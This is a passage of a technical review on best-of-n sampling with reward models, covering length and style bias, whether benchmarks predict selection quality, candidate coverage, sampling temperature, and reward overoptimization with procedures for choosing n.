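| Process reward model | 16 passes, one score per step | Results depend on how the step scores are combined |

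### Length, style and family resemblance

Best-of-n selection amplifies every feature that correlates with a high score, including irrelevant ones. In the normal model, if length has a correlation of 0.3 with the proxy reward, best-of-16 answers are on average 0.53 standard deviations longer than single draws. This difference in length grows with n in the same way as the gain in quality.

Length is a poor guide to correctness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours longer responses. Given one correct and one incorrect response, it chose the correct one 46% of the time on average over five benchmarks, and 31% of the time on programming problems. A reward model with a strong length bias could therefore do worse than chance on code.

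Differences in style can also inflate a scorer's benchmark results. Zhou and colleagues point out that the original RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, pairs responses from different language models, so a judge can often identify the better one by its formatting. Best-of-n candidates come from one model and look much more alike. This may explain why a judge with 8 billion parameters came within four points of its 70-billion-parameter version on RewardBench, but scored only 0.04 at selecting responses in JETTS, where the larger version scored 0.18.

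Malik and colleagues found another bias when they scored responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked the outputs of the model they were built from, or of its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. In ordinary best-of-n, all candidates come from the same model, so a uniform bonus doesn't change which one is selected. The bias could affect the selection if a system pools candidates from several models.

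### Do benchmark scores predict best-of-n results?

The most extensive test of whether benchmark scores predict best-of-n results comes from RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most of its subject areas, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models on this benchmark and used each one to select from 16 responses on seven other tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between the average benchmark score and the average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

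That figure depends on the range of reward models tested. Malik and colleagues publish benchmark scores and best-of-16 results for 17 reward models that they trained themselves, some deliberately on reversed preferences. The correlation is 0.91 across all 17 but drops to 0.65 without the three lowest scorers. One model with a benchmark score of 60.0 had a best-of-16 result of 53.6, while another with a benchmark score of 67.1 had a result of only 50.0. The benchmark reliably identifies bad reward models but is less useful for choosing between two good ones.

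The result also depends on the model that generates the candidates. Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak one. When they tried stronger models, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference, and results on the different tasks no longer correlated with one another. A developer with a strong reference model therefore can't assume that the 0.87 will hold.

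Three other benchmarks from 2024 found encouraging results or offered a more direct test:

- *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores brought larger best-of-n improvements in mathematics and programming. It tested candidates from a single language model with 13 billion parameters.
- Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, covered more than 49 kinds of real-world request with both pairwise and best-of-n tests, and report a positive correlation with performance on alignment tasks.
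- Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, includes 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, all from one language model per prompt and all with checkable answers. It plots the accuracy of the selected answer for every n up to 32, so it measures best-of-n directly. The best reward model preferred the correct response in 69% of mixed pairs, ranging from 79% on competition mathematics to 59% on graduate-level science questions.

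Frick and colleagues designed their benchmark mainly to predict the results of reinforcement learning, which can favour different reward models than best-of-n sampling does. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the three best reward models for best-of-16 were built on Llama and did poorly when used to train a model from the Tulu family. How well a reward model works in training is therefore weak evidence of how well it selects responses.

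*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences, gives less encouraging results. The rank correlation between its scores and best-of-n results was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two competing benchmarks. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.66 and 0.70. All the rank correlations it reports are multiples of 1/35, as expected from a ranking of six models, and with six models a correlation of 0.26 could easily arise by chance.

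*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) studied models that describe images or answer questions about them. Across eight combinations of task and model, a scorer's benchmark accuracy didn't predict how much it improved best-of-n. In one comparison, a scorer with 2 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion by 3.6 points, although the larger one had scored higher on the benchmark. These results come from images and small scorers, so they don't overturn the findings on text, but they suggest using benchmarks to make a shortlist and a direct test to make the final choice.

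### Training on best-of-n comparisons

If no existing reward model is good enough, a developer can train one on data produced by best-of-n sampling. The developer usually samples n responses to a prompt, has a person or model pick the best, and pairs it with a rejected response, which is either the worst or a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs.

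The mathematics is cleanest when the rejected response is a separate draw. With unlimited data, the learned reward equals the logarithm of how much more often a response appears as chosen than as rejected, plus a constant for each prompt. For a response at quantile *u*, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·*u*^(n−1), so when no single response is very probable the learned reward is approximately

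$$(n-1)\log u + \text{constant}$$

If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate batch of n, the learned reward becomes (n − 1)·log(*u*/(1 − *u*)). Both this formula and the earlier one rank responses correctly, but they space them differently. With n = 16, the gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles is 1.4 under the earlier formula and about 36 under this one. A wider gap makes errors from limited data less likely to reverse the order, which matters most near the top. When both responses come from the same batch, as they do in practice, the formulas are approximations that improve as n grows.

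A larger n increases all these gaps, but it also narrows the range of comparisons. The chosen responses are nearly always excellent, so the data provide little information about how to rank middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues therefore expected large n to help most when labels are scarce. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, n = 2 beat n = 8 by up to ten percentage points.

They then trained reward models on responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using an existing reward model as the source of true preferences. With n = 16, 2,048 comparisons gave the same accuracy as 8,192 comparisons with n = 2. Using n = 16 therefore needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses. Unlike in the simulation, small n never overtook large n.

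The quality of the candidates also matters. The gap between two responses grows with the probability of sampling something between them, so the data should contain many responses that fall between those the reward model must distinguish. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Pukdee and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs and did not run best-of-n with the resulting reward models, so the benefit for selection has not been shown.

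### A test to run before use

A direct test needs no new training and can reuse one pool of responses for every reward model on the shortlist.

1. Collect prompts from the intended use. Sample the candidates from the actual reference model at the settings it will run with, and make the pool several times larger than the largest n under consideration.
2. Obtain gold rewards from people who can't see the proxy scores, or from an automatic check such as a program's unit tests. Keep these prompts out of the reward model's training data.
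3. Use the subset estimator to plot gold reward against n for each reward model. Include a random draw, the greedy response and the longest candidate as baselines.
4. Compute the correlation and pairwise agreement within prompts, the rate of ties for first place, and the captured share of the possible gain. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.4, a threshold from one dataset.
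5. Compare the length and formatting of the selected responses with those of the whole pool. If selected answers are much longer, check whether people still prefer them to other candidates of similar length.
6. Reword some of the prompts without changing their meaning and score the same responses again. *RMGAP* uses this check because a reward model can pick the right response and still change its ranking when the wording changes.
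7. Compare the reward models at equal total cost, since a cheap scorer leaves room for more samples. Resample the prompts to estimate the uncertainty. With one comparison per prompt, 400 prompts determine a win rate of 74% to within about four percentage points either way.
8. Read the responses that combine the highest proxy rewards with the lowest gold rewards. They show which mistakes selection will favour as n grows.

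## Generating the candidates

Even a perfect reward model can only select from the responses that the reference model generates. When best-of-n gives poor results, the problem may be the candidates, and a better reward model or a larger n won't always fix it.

### The chance of sampling a good response

Suppose each draw has probability *p* of being good. All n draws miss with probability (1 − *p*)^n, so the chance that at least one candidate is good is

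$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| *p* | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 15% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.05 | 19% | 56% | 96% | 59 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 97% | almost 100% | 14 |

If each sample independently has a small probability *p* of being good, it takes about 3/*p* samples to have a 95% chance of at least one good candidate. Users benefit only if the scorer then picks a good one. At *p* = 0.05 and n = 64, there is a 96% chance that at least one candidate is good. If the scorer picks a good candidate half the time when one is present, the user sees a good answer in 48% of cases.

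The formula holds for one prompt, but Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that using the average *p* of many prompts overstates the share that have a good candidate. If half the prompts have *p* = 0.1 and the rest have *p* = 0, the average is 0.05, but only 50% of prompts have a good candidate at n = 64. They also show that when *p* follows a beta distribution across prompts, a common model for probabilities that vary, the share without a good candidate falls only as a power of n. If that share is proportional to 1/√n, going from 16 samples to 64 halves it, whereas if every prompt had a *p* of 0.05, the same increase would cut it from 44% to 4%.

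### Coverage rises while selection stalls

In work on mathematics and code, "coverage", or pass@n, is the share of problems on which at least one of n samples is right. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Large Language Monkeys* with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 competition mathematics problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. They also tried selecting the right answers with a reward model, a majority vote, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

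As n grows, the returned response comes from a smaller and smaller fraction of responses at the top of the reward model's ranking. The success rate therefore approaches the share of correct answers among those top-ranked responses, which more samples can't change. Coverage, by contrast, counts a correct answer regardless of where the reward model ranks it.

Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to grade-school problems that ended in the right answer and found sound reasoning in 96 of them. This suggests that most of the rare right answers were not lucky guesses, which no scorer could be expected to recognise. Where software could check the answers, the extra coverage led to more solved problems. With 250 attempts per problem, the share of real software issues that a DeepSeek model fixed rose from 15.9% to 56%.

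Later work confirms the stall for single reward models but suggests that better scoring can overcome much of it. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) drew 100 samples per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks. The first sample was right 68.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right for 91.9% of questions. Selecting answers with the reward model that had the best benchmark score raised accuracy to only 72.7%, but a weighted combination of 33 reward models and judges raised it to 87.7%. Weighting was essential, since a plain average of ten leading reward models reached only 69.1%.

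The 87.7% may overstate the method's performance, because part of the procedure groups questions by the observed ratio of right to wrong answers, which a deployed system wouldn't know. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a review of such studies, Emadi (2026) warns against using the answer key in experiments to sort questions by difficulty.

The benefit of more samples also depends on the reference model. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), best-of-n with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stopped improving at small n, while a weaker mathematics model kept improving as n grew because small sets of its samples often contained no right answer.

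### Temperature and truncation

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The *temperature* T controls how random each choice is. Sampling at temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 47%, 33% and 19%. A temperature of zero is treated as greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so all n candidates are the same and selecting among them has no effect.

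A higher temperature usually widens the spread of quality but lowers the average. In the normal model used earlier, the expected gold reward of the returned response is μ + ρσ·*m*_n, where μ and σ now describe the candidates' gold rewards. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the mean by 0.3 standard deviations and widens the spread by 20%. With a perfect scorer (ρ = 1) and n = 16, the wider spread adds 0.35 standard deviations, which outweighs the loss. It adds only 0.18 if ρ is 0.5, and only 0.21 with a perfect scorer at n = 4, so in both cases the lower temperature gives better results.

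Experiments show the same pattern. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, varied the temperature and n together for Gemma 2B on competition mathematics. The temperature with the best coverage rose with n, but when a learned verifier chose the answer, lower temperatures generally gave higher accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly as n grew at high temperatures, and improved with n only at very low ones. They suspect that the verifier wrongly scores some random outputs as good. A temperature that maximises coverage can therefore be a poor choice for best-of-n.

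*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the best temperature for coverage on a single problem doesn't depend on n. Whatever maximises *p*, the chance that one candidate is correct, also maximises 1 − (1 − *p*)^n, the chance that at least one of n is correct. On a whole benchmark, the best temperature can still rise with n. Once the easy problems are almost certain to have a correct candidate, only the hard ones affect the average, and they tend to benefit from more diversity.

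*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. They tested four models on code, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak as temperature varied. They then calculated the best possible mix of temperatures for each n. At some values of n, this mix beat any single temperature held fixed across n by about 10%, but most of the advantage disappeared when they tuned a single temperature to each n.

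They explain that splitting the samples between two temperatures gives each question only half the samples at its best setting. When success is rare, splitting helps only if a compromise temperature has less than half the success rate of each question's best one, and for most questions of similar difficulty, the good temperatures overlap too much for that. These results concern only coverage, so the best temperature may be lower with a reward model.

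No single temperature suits every system. Nakano and colleagues used 0.8 for WebGPT after tuning it with human evaluations. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found that when a majority vote picks the answer, the best range varies between models, with higher temperatures suiting models trained on data closer to the task. A developer can draw a pool at each of several temperatures, select from each pool with the scorer the system will use, and compare the curves of gold reward against n.

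*Truncation* removes improbable tokens before sampling. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallet set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.95, and *min-p* drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. Truncation limits the damage from a high temperature, but it also makes any response that requires a removed token impossible to generate, however many samples are drawn.

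### Varying the prompt or the model

Brown and colleagues used the same prompt for every sample and relied on temperature alone for diversity. They mention an alternative used by AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which attached different descriptive tags to the prompts for different samples. A developer might also reword the request, ask for a particular approach or change the worked examples in the prompt.

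Suppose prompt A gives a right answer 10% of the time on half of the problems and never on the others, while prompt B gives a right answer 10% of the time only on the other half. Sixteen samples from A alone give 41% coverage, and eight from each give 57%. If A instead succeeds 10% of the time on every problem and B never succeeds, sixteen samples from A give 81% and the mixture still gives 57%. Mixing therefore helps when different prompts suit different problems and wastes samples when one prompt is always better. The same arithmetic applies to pools from several models.

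*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that a portfolio of generators can raise coverage, the chance that a useful candidate appears, without making that candidate easier to recognise. Mixed pools can make recognition harder, because reward models give slightly higher scores to outputs from related models. When a prompt has been reworded, the scorer should still judge every candidate against the user's original request. The formulas for win rate and KL divergence in terms of n also no longer apply, since they assume that all candidates come from one reference model.

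A single small model may be a better source of candidates than a mixture of models. Brown and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on three sets of mathematics problems, though the larger model almost always did better on programming contests. The smaller model generates more candidates to reach that coverage, and most of them are wrong, so it needs a more reliable scorer.

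### Duplicate candidates

Sixteen samples may contain far fewer than sixteen different responses. If *q*_i is the probability of response *i*, the expected number of distinct candidates is

$$\sum_i \big[1-(1-q_i)^n\big]$$

Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. Sixteen draws then contain about seven distinct candidates, and 64 draws contain about 27. The coverage formula still holds because the draws are independent and *p* already reflects how concentrated the model's output is. Developers can discard exact copies before scoring to save computation, and this doesn't change the selected answer if the scorer always gives the same text the same score. Replacing the copies with different responses raises coverage, but it also adds more unusual text that the scorer may score incorrectly.

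Long answers rarely match word for word, so counting distinct strings overstates their variety. For mathematics, one can count distinct final answers. For open-ended writing, the spread of gold rewards among answers to the same prompt is more informative, since it determines how much selection can gain. Bay and Yearick's "effective number of samples" measures how precisely repeated attempts estimate a model's accuracy, not how varied the answers are.

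### Why preference-tuned models often gain less

Preference tuning raises the quality of a typical response and usually makes the responses more alike. When it does, σ falls and the gain σ·*m*_n shrinks in proportion. When Nakano and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to WebGPT, human judges preferred the result to the original model 58% of the time, compared with 68% for best-of-64 without that training. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. The researchers suggested that reinforcement learning had reduced the variety of outputs, and that both methods had exploited the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

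A smaller gain may reflect higher starting accuracy rather than lower diversity. A model that is right 60% of the time can gain at most 40 percentage points, while one right 20% of the time can gain up to 80. Comparing coverage at the same large n before and after tuning is more informative. If coverage falls, the model has become less likely to solve some problems, even if its average accuracy has risen.

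Most such comparisons involve training on tasks with checkable answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preference tuning. Chow and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning reduced Gemma 2B's coverage at n = 16 on a programming benchmark from 61.6% to 59.8%, a drop of about three of the benchmark's 164 problems. Training that accounted for the later selection raised coverage to 67.1%, which suggests that the drop depends on the training objective and can be avoided.

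In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a recurring pattern in which models trained this way lead at small n, while their base models usually lead at very large n. They caution against reading too much into this, because a model can eventually hit the right answer by chance when answers are short numbers. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing achieves 99% coverage at n = 16. They therefore propose counting only problems on which at least a set share of the samples is right.

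Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce coverage. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), reinforcement learning on competitive programming raised coverage at 256 samples to about 73%, well above its level before that training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the change in coverage at 256 samples with single-sample accuracy, because the two can move in opposite directions.

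### Finding the cause of a poor result

Emadi recommends distinguishing coverage from the accuracy of the returned answer. Comparing the two separates *generation failures*, where no candidate was good, from *selection failures*, where there was a good candidate but the scorer did not select it.

| System | Returned a right answer | Selection failure | Generation failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, n = 32, learned verifier (Chow and colleagues) | 26.8% | 33.2% | 40.0% |
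| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, n = 100, most improved selection method (Brown and colleagues) | 40.5% | 42.4% | 17.1% |
| The same, n = 10,000 | 41.4% | 57.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, n = 100, one reward model (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 72.7% | 19.2% | 8.1% |
| The same, weighted combination of scorers | 87.7% | 4.2% | 8.1% |

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the extra samples turned generation failures into selection failures and left users with almost the same results.

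Developers can diagnose their system by sampling prompts for which it returned poor answers and having people read all the candidates without seeing the scores. For open-ended tasks, developers need to choose a standard beforehand, such as whether the reader would accept the answer as it is.

If no candidate meets the standard, a better reward model can't help with that prompt. Sampling more candidates for a few such prompts shows whether good responses are rare or absent. If they are rare, a larger n or a different temperature may be enough. If they never appear, the developer needs another prompt or a stronger reference model.

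If the pool contained a good candidate, its rank shows how badly the scorer failed. A good answer that came a close second may need only a less noisy score. One near the bottom suggests a systematic error, such as scoring longer answers too highly, and more samples would give that error more chances to determine the result. Repeating the selection on a pool drawn at a lower temperature can also help, because some selection failures disappear when there are fewer strange responses for the scorer to overrate.

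## Finding the point where more samples make answers worse

Some selection failures become more common as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. Statisticians call this effect the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize the most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to best-of-n and uses the term *hacking threshold* for the point beyond which stronger selection no longer raises the true reward.

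Suppose the gold rewards of the responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error of the same size. The best of 4 candidates then scores an average of 1.46 above the mean, of which 0.73 is quality and 0.73 is error. The best of 64 scores 3.31 above the mean, again half quality and half error, so the real gain and the overestimate both more than double. With errors like these, quality rises only half as much as the score, but extra samples never make the answers worse on average.

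*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an imperfect reward model needn't produce any particular curve. Depending on the kind of error, gold reward can rise throughout as n increases, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### Quality among the highest scores

The shape of the curve depends on how good the responses are at each level of the reward model's ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(*u*) for the average gold reward of responses whose score is at quantile *u*. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is then

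$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\, du$$

As n grows, the weight *n·u*^(n−1) shifts towards the top of the ranking. The selected response comes from the top 1% of the reference model's responses 4% of the time at n = 4, 15% at n = 16, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256. A reward model that fails only in its top percentile therefore does little harm at n = 4 but a lot at n = 256.

Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V_n has at most one peak, so a developer who sees the true curve turn down doesn't need to search larger n for a higher one.

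### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Whether Q falls near the top depends partly on how often the reward model makes very large errors. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, as errors get larger, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential function, as in a power law.

Suppose half the responses are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of 0. The table gives the share of good responses among those scoring above a threshold, for three kinds of error that don't depend on quality. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error exceeds any value *t* above 1 with probability 1/*t*².

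| Score above | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 61% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

To score above 10, a good response needs an error of more than 9 and a bad one needs an error of more than 10. Under the normal distribution, an error above 9 is nearly 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so almost every response with such a score is good. Under the power law, it is only 1.23 times as likely, so such a score is only weak evidence of quality. Selection under the power law therefore helps at first and then loses its effect, as the highest scores increasingly reflect error alone.

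*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper models selection as keeping only responses that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected gold reward returns to that of an unselected response. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and quality has no upper limit, the expected gold reward grows without limit.

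The gold reward may return to average only at values of n larger than those tested. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with n up to 512, the gold reward peaked and then fell when the reward model's errors came from the heaviest-tailed distributions they tried, however well the reward model correlated with quality. With a milder heavy tail, the gold reward was still rising at n = 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually falls.

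Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the scores they found were modest and came from text so improbable that best-of-n would never draw it. A light-tailed score usually implies a light-tailed error, so these results suggest that independent heavy-tailed error isn't the usual cause of overoptimization. But experiments had already shown gold reward falling under strong selection.

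### The 2022 scaling law

Researchers had often seen overoptimization but lacked the human labels to measure it carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used each proxy to select responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

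Gold reward rose and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the gold reward of best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where R is the gain over a single draw, *a* sets the initial rate of improvement and *b* the rate at which overoptimization reduces it. They chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000 and report that its predictions were accurate.

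The peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gain is *a*²/(4*b*). In an invented case with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, where the divergence is 4 nats. The divergence is close to log n − 1 at large n, so log n is about 5 and n is about 148.

| n | KL divergence, in nats | *d* | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
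| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Every n from 64 to about 370 gives at least 98% of the maximum gain, and 16 samples give 90%. The exact peak is therefore hard to locate, but finding it is unnecessary. Its location also depends strongly on *b*. Lowering *b* to 0.2 moves the peak to about n = 1,400, and raising it to 0.3 moves it to about n = 43, so a developer can't take the best n from another system.

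Larger proxies did better, and *a* and *b* changed smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely did better than chance. Training for one pass on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training for four passes on the same comparisons was no better than training for one.

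Gao and colleagues also tried a reference model with 6 billion parameters. It gained less from selection because it started with a higher gold reward, but that reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning against the same proxies needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. A divergence limit in nats that is safe for one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

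The experiment has two main weaknesses as a guide to human preferences. The proxies and the gold model shared an architecture and may have made similar errors, which would hide some overoptimization. A gold model also can't reveal cases where human labels differ from what people want, such as when a labeller picks an answer that only looks right.

### When errors depend on quality

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to longer answers without limit. Selection then picks answers that are longer than is useful to people. Kwa and colleagues likewise suggest that the reward model's errors weren't independent of quality, and that the features that earned undeserved scores also made the responses worse.

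Such dependence can cause a decline even when every distribution is normal. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies tasks where each answer is right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. In a pair with one right and one wrong answer, the right one scores higher 71% of the time. But the scores of wrong answers vary more, so with enough samples the highest-scoring answer is usually wrong. If half of all responses are right, accuracy rises from 50% for a single draw to about 64% at n = 5, then falls back to 50% by n = 64.

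Yano and colleagues estimate where the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one:

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with *c* for correct answers and *w* for wrong ones. The formula applies only when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation. In the example, it gives a best n of about 7, close to the true peak. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.3 instead, it gives about 260, but accuracy peaks near n = 16. The formula shows why a small difference in standard deviation matters so much, but it can greatly overestimate the best n. Yano and colleagues describe it as a crossover scale, not an exact optimum.

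They also scored 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics and programming problems, using six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for an eventual decline are common even with recent reward models.

### How often the decline happens at practical values of n

Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, using 32 responses per prompt from pools that Frick and colleagues had published. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six combinations, all involving programming. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Selecting with three others made programming answers worse at every n above 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by n = 32. The model that lost 7.6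 points had 340 billion parameters, so large reward models can have this problem too.

A decline looks rare below n = 32 outside programming, but these results don't cover larger n. In a separate test on mathematics, with up to 256 answers per problem, no reward model showed a clear decline when it received both question and answer in the usual chat format. When one model received only the answer, without that format, its best n fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy dropped by six percentage points between n = 4 and n = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the chat format did not produce a clear decline, so the format change may have caused much of the failure. A developer could therefore cause overoptimization by accident by giving the reward model input in the wrong format.

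### How preference data limit the gain

More preference data should make stronger selection safe, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ and prove that the gain over the reference model satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

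where K is the permitted KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first term inside the minimum, K, gives the square-root limit on the gain at a given divergence. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected quality is the average. No method can do better than picking the best of those 2*pM* responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

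With *p* = 0.01 and M = 10,000, about 200 of the compared responses are relevant, and the second limit is 3.3σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 20%, to 3.9σ.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget K should grow in line with log(*pM*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is a stylised measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the advice amounts to increasing the number of samples, n, in proportion to *M*. The rule doesn't give a starting value for n, because developers can't measure *p* directly. The bound is also only a ceiling on what a method can achieve, so it doesn't prove that the gold reward falls once K exceeds the budget.

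Their experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons for each training prompt. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which each proxy gave the highest gold reward.

The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation between training sets, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The returns from extra data diminish quickly, since √(log M) grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The exact form is less certain, because for the smallest proxy log M fitted about as well with noiseless labels and slightly better with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies with noiseless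 labels, the evidence favoured √(log M).

These fits describe the height of the peak, not its location, so the experiment doesn't directly test the advice on the KL budget. It used no human labels, and its noisy labels came from the Bradley–Terry model. Aouad and colleagues checked the result for an idealised form of reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses, without training a language model. They added data only by adding prompts, so the experiment can't show whether new prompts help more than extra comparisons on existing ones.

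### A procedure for setting n

None of these formulas gives a safe n for a particular system, so the developer has to measure the curve.

1. Choose a gold measure that plays no part in selection, as in the test for comparing reward models. If it is itself a reward model, avoid one from the selector's own family, which could put the peak too late.
2. Plot gold reward against n with the subset estimator, separately for each kind of task, since a decline in programming can disappear in an average over all requests.
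3. Check the top of the ranking directly. If the highest-scoring eighth of each pool has a lower average gold reward than the whole pool, selection is already failing there.
4. Choose n on half of the prompts and test it on the other half, because the highest point on a noisy curve is itself subject to the winner's curse. Take the smallest n whose gold reward is close to the maximum.
5. Ask people to compare the answers selected at that n with those selected at a quarter of it and at four times it, without knowing which is which.
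6. Repeat the measurement after any change to the reward model, the reference model, the sampling temperature or the mix of prompts.

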